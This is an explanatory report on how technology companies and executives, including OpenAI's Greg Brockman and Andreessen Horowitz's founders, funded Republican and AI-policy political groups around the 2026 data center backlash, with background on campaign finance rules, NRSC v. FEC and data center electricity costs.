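# Tech Industry Money for Republican Senate Groups During the 2026 Data Center Backlash

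## How donors' money reaches a Senate race

On October 27, 2026, a week before the US midterm elections, National Memo's *Fearing Data Center Backlash, Tech Oligarchs Pour Millions Into GOP Campaign* (2026) reported that three of the biggest groups backing Republican Senate candidates had together received millions from Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and other supporters of data center construction. The next day, Shaw's *House Dems’ Super PAC Attacks Republicans Over Data Center Money* (2026) reported that House Majority PAC, the House Democratic leadership's outside spending group, had taken more than $10 million from donors with financial ties to the same industry. Since late September, the PAC had run ads in at least nine House races accusing Republicans of doing favors for data center companies.

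The three Republican groups fall under two sets of legal rules. The National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC) is a party committee, an official campaign arm that may work directly with candidates but may accept donations only up to legal limits. Senate Leadership Fund, which is allied with Republican Senate leaders, and MAGA Inc., the main group supporting President Trump, are super PACs. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. House Majority PAC is also a super PAC.

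Super PACs date from 2010, when *Citizens United* and other court decisions struck down limits on spending independent of candidates and parties. The judges reasoned that money cannot corrupt a politician who never controls it. The Brennan Center doubts this in *Unprecedented Big Money Surge for Super PAC Tied to Trump* (2025), given the size of the gifts and the close connections between super PACs and politicians.

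### What a data center is

A data center is a building full of computers that stores data and runs online services, including AI models. AI companies need so many because a model uses computing power both in training, the long computation that produces it, and every time someone asks it a question. Associated Press' *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (2026) put planned US data center spending by Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft at more than $700 billion. Those companies therefore have a large financial stake in whether communities, some of them angry about electricity bills, allow construction.

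Counts of data centers vary by source. Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (2026), which used the directory Data Center Map, reported more than 3,000 in operation in the spring and more than 1,500 in development. In August, Axios' *GOP issues stark warning to AI companies* reported more than 4,000 online and over 3,000 proposed or in progress. Cleanview's *Data centers*, a tracker that checks sites against satellite images, listed 1,571 operating on December 5, 2026, with 604 under construction and 3,064 planned.

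The figures differ mostly because the sources define a data center differently. Cleanview counts buildings, while some directories count facilities, and a facility may be one of ten rooms in a single building. The increase from Pew's figure to Axios' therefore doesn't mean that a thousand new data centers appeared in a few months. Cleanview counts about two planned data centers for every working one.

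### The legal routes

A company can give its own money, known as treasury funds. Akin Gump's *Before Contributing to a Super PAC this Election Season* (2022), written for business clients, explains that federal law bars corporations from giving this money to federal candidates, party committees or ordinary PACs, but lets them give it to super PACs if they are not federal contractors. *Contribution limits*, the 2025-26 table from the Federal Election Commission (the agency that publishes donation and spending reports), sets no limit on gifts to super PACs. Amazon therefore could not lawfully give treasury funds to the NRSC, but a company with no federal contracts could give Senate Leadership Fund $50 million in one transfer. The super PAC must then report the company's name, the date and the amount.

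Companies may not give to parties or candidates, but they can lawfully set up a PAC that does. A company may pay to establish the PAC, run it and solicit donations for it. The money the PAC gives must come from voluntary donations by a restricted group, typically senior executives and eligible employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* (2026). Each donor may give the PAC up to $5,000 a year. The PAC may then give a candidate up to $5,000 per election, or $10,000 for a Senate nominee who runs in a primary and a general election.

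A company PAC may give $15,000 a year to the NRSC's general account and another $45,000 a year to each of the committee's two special accounts, one for recounts and other legal proceedings and one for headquarters buildings. The FEC's table also lists a special account for the presidential convention, but only a party's national committee may keep one. These limits apply to "multicandidate" PACs, which have been registered for six months, have more than 50 donors and have given to at least five federal candidates. Nearly every established company PAC qualifies. Both the PAC and the NRSC report the gift, so it appears in the public record twice.

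An executive can personally give the party more than the company's PAC can. An individual can give up to $3,500 per election to a candidate, $44,300 a year to the NRSC's general account and $132,900 a year to each special account. The FEC adjusts these limits for inflation, but not the limits for multicandidate PACs. Individuals can give any amount to a super PAC. Committees must list the employer and occupation of anyone who gives more than $200 in a year, and reporters rely on those entries to connect personal donations to an industry.

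A joint fundraising committee lets a candidate and a party raise money together. A donor can write one check for up to the participants' combined contribution limits, and the committee divides the money among them. Before a 2026 primary, an individual could give $317,100 to a committee joining one Senate candidate with the NRSC: $7,000 for the candidate's two elections, $44,300 for the party's general account and $265,800 for its special accounts. Describing the full amount as a gift to the candidate would overstate the candidate's share about 45 times over. The joint committee reports the donor, and each participant reports its share.

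A dark money group is a nonprofit that can spend on politics without naming its donors. It is usually a 501(c)(4), named after the section of the tax code for social welfare organizations. It can accept donations of any size, buy its own ads, and give money to super PACs. A super PAC that receives this money reports the nonprofit's name, but the public can't see who gave to the nonprofit. The Brennan Center found that Securing American Greatness, a pro-Trump nonprofit, had given $13.8 million to the super PAC MAGA Inc. by mid-2025. The Brennan Center later reported that a group with undisclosed donors, in all likelihood the same one, gave MAGA Inc. more than $21 million over all of 2025.

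The public sometimes knows who is behind a "dark money" group. Build American AI is a 501(c)(4) with about $50 million in cash, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026), and it has ties to Leading the Future, a super PAC network that favors light AI regulation. Sludge's *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (2026) names the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president among its backers. No public filing shows how much each backer gave, or when.

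### When the public finds out

National party committees report to the FEC by the 20th of each month, covering the previous month. Super PACs can choose to report monthly or quarterly in an election year. In an odd-numbered year, quarterly filers normally report only twice, so a gift made in July 2025 might not be disclosed until the end of January 2026.

The law sets reporting deadlines around an election at fixed intervals. Committees active in the November 3 election had to file a report by October 22, covering money received through October 14. The next report, covering money received through November 23, was due on December 3. The two late-October articles could therefore draw, at most, on donations that super PACs and party committees had received by October 14.

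Candidates' campaigns must notify the FEC within 48 hours of receiving any contribution of $1,000 or more in the last weeks before an election. Super PACs and party committees do not have to file these notices for contributions they receive, but they must report independent expenditures (spending for or against a candidate that is not coordinated with any campaign) within 24 hours if they make them shortly before an election. In the final days, a voter could therefore look up a super PAC's spending in Ohio but not its most recent donors.

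### What "Amazon gave" can mean

"Amazon gave" could describe a payment from Amazon's treasury, a gift from its employee-funded PAC, or a personal check from an employee or board member. Money given to the NRSC cannot lawfully have come from the treasury, but a super PAC can accept money from all three sources, so readers need the filing to identify which one gave.

A company's total can double depending on whether it includes an executive's personal donations. MAGA Inc.'s largest donation in the first half of 2025 was $25 million connected with Energy Transfer, a pipeline company. According to the Brennan Center's breakdown, half came from the company and half from its chief executive, Kelcy Warren. Counting only the company's money gives $12.5 million, while counting all money "linked to" the company gives $25 million. Another $5 million came from Tools for Humanity, an AI company that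 Sam Altman founded. Altman also runs OpenAI, but listing the gift under OpenAI would credit it with another company's money.

The distinction between personal and company money matters most for OpenAI. NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave MAGA Inc. $25 million in the fall of 2025. Until that September, Brockman's largest federal contribution had been $2,700, to Hillary Clinton's campaign in 2016. Legally, the $25 million was the couple's money, not the company's. When asked about it, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to Brockman's own post on the couple's decision to get involved in politics, but the reasons he gave there were about how the United States should develop AI. It seems fair to call the gift AI money but wrong to attribute it to OpenAI.

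Shaw's $10 million figure for House Majority PAC uses a broad definition that includes donors with financial ties to the data center buildout, among them a Microsoft director, the chief executive of the chipmaker AMD and the president of a firm building a $4 billion campus in Texas. National Memo's opening sentences, by contrast, name companies. The two totals can't be used to compare the parties unless the definitions are matched.

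### Companies that sell to the government

The largest technology companies are also affected by a ban on political contributions from federal contractors. Contractors may not give to any federal candidate, party or political committee, and the FEC's *Federal government contractors (2024)* confirms that this includes super PACs. The ban begins when the government requests proposals or negotiations open, whichever is earlier, and lasts until the work is complete or negotiations end, so even a losing bidder is covered while it bids. The ban does not apply to state and local elections.

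The ban on contractor contributions has wide exceptions. A contractor's officers, employees and stockholders may give their own money, provided the company does not reimburse them. The company may also run a PAC, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) expressly lets it spend treasury money on the PAC's administration and fundraising. Of the routes above, the ban in practice blocks only a check from the company's treasury. It also covers gifts to "any person for any political purpose," which on its face would include gifts for a nonprofit's federal election work, but outsiders can hardly check for violations when the nonprofit does not name its donors.

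Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Palantir receive billions of dollars in federal contracts, according to OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics. Google's public sector arm has said it signed a federal contract for $200 million. Donating corporate funds to Senate Leadership Fund or MAGA Inc. is legally risky for companies like these, though not necessarily unlawful, because much depends on which corporate entity holds the contract and which one donates.

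*FEC Punishes Major Oil Company for Super PAC Contributions* (2022), by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes how the FEC penalized Marathon Petroleum for giving to super PACs as a federal contractor. Marathon gave $1.5 million to two super PACs in 2019 and 2020 while one of its offices was bidding for, and then carrying out, a $1 million contract to supply jet fuel to a defense agency. The lawyers who approved the gifts did not know about the contract. Marathon got its money back from the super PACs and argued that, had the lawyers known, an affiliate without federal contracts would lawfully have made the same gifts. The commissioners still voted 6-0 to penalize the company. The penalty was $85,000, less than 6 percent of what it had given.

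A fine of that size may do little to deter a large company, and the ban doesn't stop every contractor from giving. The Washington Examiner's *Millions in possibly illegal contributions have flooded politics this year* traced contractors' contributions to super PACs on both sides, including MAGA Inc. and House Majority PAC. Craig Holman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told the paper that many contractors treat the FEC's weak enforcement as an invitation. A company's name on a super PAC's donor list therefore doesn't prove that its contribution was legal.

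### NRSC v. FEC

Until the summer of 2026, a party committee had two ways to spend on a Senate race. It could coordinate its spending with the candidate up to a cap, which depended on the state's population and ranged from $130,600 to about $4.1 million in 2026. It could also spend without limit through a separate unit that was not allowed to discuss strategy with the campaign.

The NRSC and its House counterpart sued in November 2022 to remove the caps, together with JD Vance, then a Senate candidate, and Steve Chabot, then a House member. They lost in a federal appeals court in September 2024 because the Supreme Court had upheld the caps in 2001. On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court overruled its 2001 decision 6–3 and held that the caps violate the First Amendment.

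The justices disagreed with the 2001 ruling about what the government may try to prevent. The earlier Court had worried about donors' "undue influence" on officeholders, and about donors evading the candidate limit by giving a large sum to the party, which then spends it as the candidate wishes. According to the FEC's summary of the new opinion, *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), only preventing the exchange of money for official action, or the appearance of it, can now justify a limit. The majority thought other rules were enough to prevent evasion: the ordinary contribution limits, public disclosure, and the earmarking rule, which treats a gift to the party that the donor directs to a candidate as a gift to that candidate. An executive may therefore give to the NRSC but may not instruct it to spend the money on one senator.

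Covington, in *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026), notes that the ruling left the limits on contributions from company PACs and individuals in place, but still expects power to shift toward the national parties. Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (2026), in *NRSC v. FEC*, are more cautious. They agree that parties have become more attractive to donors and foresee more joint fundraising committees, but point out that parties still cannot take corporate money and that their contribution limits are tiny compared with what a super PAC may accept. The second view seems more accurate for technology donors, since a company still cannot give its treasury money to the NRSC.

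The party did quickly change how it used the money it already had. *Republican coordinated campaign spending surges after US Supreme Court ruling* (Kruzel, 2026) reports, based on FEC filings, that the NRSC made coordinated expenditures in nine Senate races in July and August and exceeded the old caps in all nine, by a combined $42 million. In Ohio it spent about $11 million for Senator Jon Husted, whose own campaign committees had spent $4.9 million in the first 18 months of the race. By comparison, the NRSC and the Republican National Committee may together give a Senate candidate only $62,000 directly, and coordinated spending does not count against that limit.

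Party money also began to buy more airtime. Broadcasters must sell candidates ads at a discounted rate, the "lowest unit charge," and the Trump administration changed federal policy so that party committees also qualify for it on coordinated ads. Democratic candidates challenged the policy in court, but the Supreme Court allowed it to operate from September 4 while the case continued. The cheaper ads depended on both this policy and the June ruling, although ABC News' *What the Supreme Court's decision on campaign spending means for the midterms* (2026) presented them as a result of the ruling. In a memo arguing its advantage, the NRSC said that outside groups pay 3 to 13 times the discounted rates. Even at the low end of that range, a dollar in the NRSC's general account could buy as much television airtime as three dollars in a super PAC.

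### One company PAC and one executive

A technology company's PAC and one of the company's executives could each give the NRSC the legal maximum in both years of the 2025-26 cycle.

| Recipient | Company PAC, two years | One executive, two years |
|---|---|---|
| NRSC general account | $30,000 | $88,600 |
| NRSC recount and legal account | $90,000 | $265,800 |
| NRSC headquarters account | $90,000 | $265,800 |
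| NRSC, all accounts | $210,000 | $620,200 |
| A super PAC | No limit | No limit |

The limits apply to each calendar year, so a PAC that skipped 2025 could give only $105,000 in all. Of the full $210,000, $180,000 goes to accounts for legal and building expenses, and only the $30,000 in the general account can pay for ads. At the largest discount in the NRSC's memo, that $30,000 buys airtime that would cost a super PAC $390,000.

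A company PAC can also give unlimited amounts to a super PAC, but only from money its employees have contributed, which is capped at $5,000 each per year. A wealthy executive can give as much of their own money as they like. The Brockmans' $25 million to MAGA Inc. was about 119 times the most a company PAC could give the NRSC over the cycle, and more than 800 times the portion of that maximum that could be spent on broadcast ads.

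## How tech donors built their political groups, 2025 to early 2026

Some of the tech industry's largest gifts to Republicans came before data centers became a national campaign issue in the spring of 2026. Greg and Anna Brockman, for example, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc. in September 2025. An October 2026 National Memo headline attributed the industry's gifts to fear of a data center backlash, but that does not easily explain the earlier ones. In 2025 the industry's main fight in Washington was over state AI laws, and it lost a Senate vote on them 99–1 that July.

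### The inauguration

The first large gifts paid for Trump's inauguration in January 2025. An inaugural committee may take any amount directly from a company's treasury, and it spends the money on ceremonies and parties, not on campaigns. Amazon, Meta, Google and Nvidia gave $1 million each, according to Massoglia's *Money in Politics Roundup* (Brennan Center, 2025). Massoglia puts Microsoft's gift at $750,000, while *Big Tech Embraces Trump*, by Public Citizen, an advocacy group critical of the companies, puts it at $1 million.

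Public Citizen counted $35 million from technology companies and executives, excluding the cryptocurrency industry, or about 15 percent of the $239 million it said the committee raised. Amazon also streamed the ceremony, and Public Citizen valued the streaming at another $1 million.

Fortune's *Sam Altman says Trump will ‘lead our country into the age of AI’* (2024) ran under a headline that wrongly credited OpenAI with a $1 million gift. The Associated Press story beneath it described a personal donation by Altman, the company's chief executive. Altman had once been a registered Democrat and had given six-figure sums to support Joe Biden's 2020 campaign and Senate Democrats.

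### The Senate vote and the tax law

In the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws. At a Senate hearing in May, Altman said it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules. Supporters of the moratorium argued that differing state laws would slow American companies competing with China. Opponents answered that Congress was offering no rules to replace the ones it would block.

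*Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) describes how the proposal failed. Its sponsors first softened the ban so that states regulating AI would instead lose federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure. Most Republican governors still opposed it. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then negotiated a five-year version that exempted some laws protecting children and performers. Blackburn backed out and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in a motion to delete the whole provision. The Senate approved the motion shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1.

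The 99–1 margin overstates the opposition. Cruz voted to delete the provision after his compromise collapsed, and Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, who opposed the provision, said that hours earlier it had looked as if it might survive. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the wider bill, was the only senator to vote against deletion.

Massoglia found that Altman gave Cruz and Blackburn $3,300 each, the legal maximum, in October 2024. Altman later gave the maximum to Tillis. Blackburn still led the fight against the moratorium. Gifts that small are weak evidence for or against influence, but their size may help explain why the industry's donors turned to groups that can accept millions.

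The rest of the bill became law on July 4 and gave companies building data centers a large tax benefit. Businesses normally deduct the cost of equipment over several years. The law permanently lets them deduct the full cost in the year they start using it, if they acquired it after January 19, 2025. Servers qualify, but the buildings that house them generally do not. At the 21 percent corporate tax rate, a profitable company that buys $1 billion of servers saves $210 million in the year it starts using them. Under the previous rules for 2025, it would have saved about $109 million that year and the rest later.

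The total deduction is the same either way, but companies get the cash sooner, which matters a great deal to those spending hundreds of billions of dollars. The law also restored immediate deductions for research done in the United States. Companies in any industry can use both provisions. Congress passed them two months before the Brockmans' gift.

### Leading the Future

On August 22, 2025, about seven weeks after the Senate vote, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million to a new super PAC, Leading the Future. They run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. Days later the group announced itself as a $100 million network. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*, listed its other backers as Greg Brockman, the investor Ron Conway, the Palantir co-founder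 Joe Lonsdale and the AI company Perplexity. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported the failed moratorium. The timing suggests that the Senate defeat prompted the network more than any dispute over data centers did, although its founders may have begun planning earlier.

The founders hired one strategist from each party. Josh Vlasto had been press secretary to Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader. Zac Moffatt runs the consulting firm Targeted Victory. Its clients include every major Republican national and state committee, according to the network's launch announcement in AlbanyCEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025).

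Leading the Future collects most of the money and passes it to its affiliated groups. Think Big supports and opposes candidates in Democratic races, and American Mission does the same in Republican races. Build American AI, the network's dark money nonprofit, runs issue campaigns.

Four people supplied more than nine-tenths of the disclosed money. The Brockmans together gave $25 million on September 12, 2025, and Andreessen and Horowitz each gave another $12.5 million on February 11, 2026. The network's super PACs had raised $80.8 million by the fall of 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which tracks the network's filings. Conway's $500,000 was the next largest gift, and Perplexity gave $100,000.

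The network said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found only $50.8 million in its super PACs' filings for that year. The difference is probably pledges and money given to the nonprofit. The Brockmans, for example, had pledged $50 million and paid half.

### The crypto model

The founders modeled Leading the Future on Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies and investors funded for the 2024 elections. Like Leading the Future, Fairshake had affiliates, supported friendly candidates in both parties and attacked skeptics. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $70 million to crypto super PACs that cycle. Vlasto works for both networks.

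The crypto industry spent $40 million to help Republican Bernie Moreno win the Ohio Senate seat held by Sherrod Brown, a Democrat and crypto skeptic. It also spent $10 million each to support two Democrats who won, Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona. Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, spent another $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost California's Senate primary. In 2025 Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar.

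CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) put Fairshake's 2024 spending at $200 million, which is probably too high. Massoglia wrote in October 2025 that the $141 million Fairshake then held was more than it and its affiliates had spent on the 2024 election. CNBC's figure may include money that Fairshake raised but did not spend.

A super PAC can influence politicians without changing the result of a race. Fairshake's victories don't prove that its money decided the races, since Moreno, for instance, won in a state that Trump carried by 11 points. Molly White, the researcher and industry critic of Citation Needed, told NPR that AI groups would use their victories to threaten other candidates, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. A senator who has seen a super PAC spend $40 million against a colleague may avoid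 the subject, and then the super PAC doesn't need to spend anything in that senator's race.

### The Brockmans and MAGA Inc.

The Brockmans gave $50 million in the fall of 2025, including their gift to Leading the Future. Each spouse gave $12.5 million to MAGA Inc. on the same day, according to the group's filings. By comparison, OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and Nvidia together spent $50.9 million on federal lobbying in all of 2025, according to the watchdog group Issue One.

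MAGA Inc. did not depend on the Brockmans. It had raised $198.9 million between the 2024 election and the end of June 2025, before the couple gave anything. It raised another $102 million in the second half of the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026), and about a quarter of that came from the Brockmans. Their share was about 9 percent of the group's total for the calendar year, which NOTUS put at more than $289 million.

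The group depended on very rich donors. The Brennan Center's *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026) found that 96 percent of the money raised since the 2024 election came from donors of $1 million or more, and 62 percent from donors of $5 million or more. The largest donor was Foris Dax, the parent of Crypto.com, which gave $30 million. Although Trump cannot run again, no president's super PAC had previously raised a fifth as much in the year after an election.

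The Brockmans gave their money to MAGA Inc., where Trump's allies would decide how to spend it. They may well have expected it to help Republicans in the midterms, but it would be misleading to describe the money, when they gave it, as a gift to Republican Senate candidates. MAGA Inc. began 2026 with more than $304 million in cash. By early February it had spent only $1.7 million since the 2024 election, all of it on a House special election in Tennessee, and had published no plan for the rest.

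The Federal Election Commission lost its quorum in May 2025 and still lacked one in October, so its commissioners could not vote to penalize donors or committees for improper gifts.

In a New Year's Eve post explaining the gifts, Brockman praised Trump's "willingness to engage directly with the AI community" and his "growth-focused mindset" (Lubin, *Trump’s biggest donors in 2025 were AI CEOs, a TikTok board member*). He also told Wired in early 2026 that he was spending more on politics because public opinion was turning against AI, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE*.

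That remark is the best evidence from this period that a backlash motivated a donor, but it concerns AI in general. The Pew poll that Gizmodo cited, from September 2025, covered matters such as creativity and the risks to society. In it, 57 percent of Americans rated those risks as high, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Brockman also gave this explanation months after making the gifts. AI's unpopularity probably worried him, but the remark doesn't show that he was thinking of voters' objections to data centers.

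### Meta's state groups

Meta concentrated instead on state politics. In 2025 it created the American Technology Excellence Project, which works nationwide, and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. Engadget's *Meta to launch national super PAC against AI regulation* reported that the company was putting "tens of millions" into the national group, which aims to elect state candidates from both parties. A Republican strategist runs that group with help from a Democratic consulting firm. Brian Rice, a Meta vice president, told Quartz that inconsistent state rules threatened American innovation and investment in AI.

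Meta funded these groups to support candidates for state office, so their money should not be counted as gifts for Republican Senate candidates. Their purpose is still relevant, because Meta lists among its goals on its political engagement page policies that let it build and maintain "the physical infrastructure that powers our services," which largely means data centers. States and localities decide much of what a company may build and where, so a company worried about construction has good reason to spend on state races.

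### Public First

In November 2025 two former House members, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded a rival network, Public First, to support candidates who want stronger AI rules. They planned to spend $50 million to $100 million on the 2026 elections. The blogger danieleth had predicted that the AI industry would dominate its area of politics as crypto had, but wrote in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that he no longer thought so because the industry now had a well-funded opponent.

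The network has three super PACs and a dark money nonprofit, Public First Action. Its best-known donor is Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI employees. Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift on February 12, saying that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing AI safeguards and that it wanted to be involved. It supported openness from companies about the risks of their most powerful models, tighter export controls on AI chips, and rules aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks. It opposed preemption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards first.

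When it gave Public First Action another $20 million in July, Anthropic (2026) said the group could not use either gift to influence an election. By that account, NPR was wrong in June to describe Anthropic as backing super PACs. The restriction probably matters less than it appears to, because a group that receives $40 million for public education can put more of its other money into campaigns, and outsiders cannot check how it divides its money between the two.

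Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so about three-quarters of that had come from donors other than Anthropic. Carson told CNBC that those donors included employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X.

### One national framework

In the launch announcement quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, Leading the Future promised to fight policies that would hold back innovation, obstruct AI's benefits or hand China "global AI superiority." It wants what Vlasto called a "broad, national, consistent framework" instead of differing state laws. NOTUS described the phrase "national regulatory framework" as an industry euphemism for blocking state laws. Vlasto denied that the group opposed state laws and pointed to its support for New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI companies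 to publish their safeguards and report safety incidents.

The history of that act only partly supports him. Governor Kathy Hochul had legislators weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties before it became law, and Leading the Future supported the weakened version. The group also spent about $8 million in a 2026 House primary to defeat Alex Bores, a sponsor who had pushed for the stronger version.

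Public First is also open to a national standard. Carson said preempting state laws would be natural if the federal government produced a comprehensive approach. The networks disagree mostly about how strict the federal rules should be before Congress overrides the states.

After a second attempt at preemption failed in Congress, Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on December 11, 2025. The executive order directs the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the effect depends on judges or Congress. The order also asks the president's advisers to draft a preemption bill that leaves alone state laws on child safety and, apart from general permitting reforms, on data center infrastructure. Even if Congress passed such a bill, states could still restrict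 data centers.

The donors did want data centers built faster. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Altman stood with him to announce Stargate, a $500 billion data center project. At a White House gathering that September, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg promised to invest at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028, citing data centers. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 listed more than 90 federal actions, many to promote infrastructure or remove regulations.

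At that stage the donors were asking the government for help with data center construction, and there is little sign that they expected to have to defend it in elections. Leading the Future created a committee for candidates who favor data centers only late in the 2026 cycle, and the committee began running ads in mid-October. If the group's founders had been worried about a backlash in August 2025, they would probably have created the committee sooner.

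### The critics and the donors

The Brennan Center argued that many of MAGA Inc.'s donors stood to gain from Trump's policies and that the group's fundraising was a "stark example" of his transactional governing. Its clearest examples came from outside the AI industry. Benjamin Landa gave $5 million and became ambassador to Hungary. Elizabeth Fago gave $1 million, and weeks later Trump pardoned her son, who had pleaded guilty to tax crimes. Its only comment on the Brockmans was that the industry had favored Trump's approach to AI.

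Public Citizen listed favors that it said technology companies had already won, including the order on state AI laws, federal support for data center construction and weaker enforcement. It noted that the government loosened export limits on Nvidia's chips after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a $1 million-a-head dinner for MAGA Inc. The timing suggests that the dinner may have helped, but Huang was also lobbying officials directly, and Trump had favored the industry since his first day back in office, when he rescinded Biden's AI rules. The industry also failed twice that year to get a Republican Congress to preempt state AI laws.

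Public Citizen says the industry spent $653 million to win favor with Trump and Republicans. Elon Musk and Jeff Yass, an investor in TikTok's parent company, account for $477 million of that, or 73 percent. The total includes spending on the 2024 campaign, legal settlements and money Amazon paid for a documentary about Melania Trump. It also includes $5 million from Asha Jadeja, an early Google investor, who told NOTUS that immigration and voter ID had turned her against the Democrats. Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft are not among its election donors, the smallest of whom gave $1 million. In this period, the largest known political gifts from the companies building the most data centers went to the inauguration, to Trump's projects and, in Meta's case, to state politics.

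Jadeja said that giving to MAGA Inc. brought no privileges "except sincere thank you," and Meta says it expects nothing in return for its campaign contributions. Such denials are hard to test, because a donor can benefit from a policy without having asked for it in exchange for a donation.

OpenAI gave a more specific reply in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on June 1. The company said that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign and had no employee-funded PAC. It said the Brockmans supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that it neither directed the network nor had any view into its operations. A Wikipedia summary reprinted in The Washington Times' *Leading the Future*, which is a weak source, says that OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, held talks with his counterpart at Andreessen Horowitz before the launch.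 That would tie the company more closely to the network's origins. Unless OpenAI changed its practice over the summer, the October reports that listed it among the donors were describing gifts from people who work there.

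## How data centers became a campaign issue, spring and summer 2026

When AI investors launched the Leading the Future network in August 2025, American voters were about evenly divided on whether they wanted a data center near them. A year later, opponents outnumbered supporters five to one. Both findings come from surveys by Embold Research for Heatmap, a climate news outlet.

By then more than 530 counties and towns had restricted or banned data centers, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Most disputes concerned a single project. In May, for example, demonstrators at Utah's Capitol protested against Stratos, a proposed site described in Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). It would cover about 40,000 acres, almost three times the area of Manhattan.

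Opponents in different states made similar complaints about higher electricity bills, water use, noise, lost land, tax breaks, secret negotiations and the small number of permanent jobs. The evidence is much better for some of these complaints than for others.

### Electricity bills

Data centers can raise other people's electricity bills by making power scarce. Ohio and Pennsylvania belong to PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds capacity auctions, in which power plants offer to be available at peak demand in a future year. It accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough capacity, and the last offer it accepts sets the price for every plant.

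Suppose 100 plants are available at $1 each and the next three at $3. If PJM needs all 103, the total cost rises from $100 to $309, because the first 100 plants also get the higher price. Utilities then pass the cost on to customers. A small increase in demand can therefore raise bills a lot if nobody can build new plants in time.

In PJM's July 2024 auction, the price rose from about $29 to $270 per megawatt per day, and the total cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that to data centers, including some that utilities expected but nobody had built yet. Customers began paying the higher charges in June 2025. Both 2025 auctions reached a price cap that Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, had negotiated with PJM.

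The auction sets one price for most of the region, so a household in Ohio pays more because of data centers in Virginia. Blocking a data center may protect a town's land and water, but it will hardly change the town's electricity bills.

Data centers also need new power lines and substations. A utility typically recovers the cost of this equipment, plus a profit, from its customers over several decades. If regulators treat the equipment as part of the shared grid, households pay for some of it even when only one company needed it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counted $4.3 billion of these upgrades in seven PJM states in 2024.

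The Townhall opinion column *Is Gov DeWine Uncovering Data Center Realities* (2026) says customers have already paid that amount, but most of it will reach their bills gradually. The seven states have about 64 million residents, so the upgrades cost less than $70 a person before financing costs and profit. Upgrades in later years would add to this.

Regulators can make data centers pay more of these costs. In July 2025 Ohio's utility commission required new large data centers served by AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less. In June 2026 Ohio House Democrats (2026) asked Governor Mike DeWine, a Republican, to create a separate statewide rate class for large data centers before PJM bought additional power in the fall.

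New demand can also lower bills, because much of a utility's spending goes on poles, wires and plants that cost the same however much electricity people use. For example, a utility with $100 million a year in fixed costs that sells 1 million megawatt-hours a year has fixed costs of $100 per megawatt-hour. If a data center then buys another 250,000 megawatt-hours a year and connecting it adds $10 million a year to fixed costs, the fixed cost per megawatt-hour falls to $88. If connecting it adds $40 million, the fixed cost rises to $112. Other customers gain only if the added cost stays below $25 million a year.

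Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that growth in a state's electricity demand tended to reduce its average retail electricity price between 2019 and 2024. The Consumer Choice Center, a free-market advocacy group, argues in *Evaluating Data Center Policy* that places with many data centers are not seeing the trend of rising prices, and blames the steepest increases on states' energy policies.

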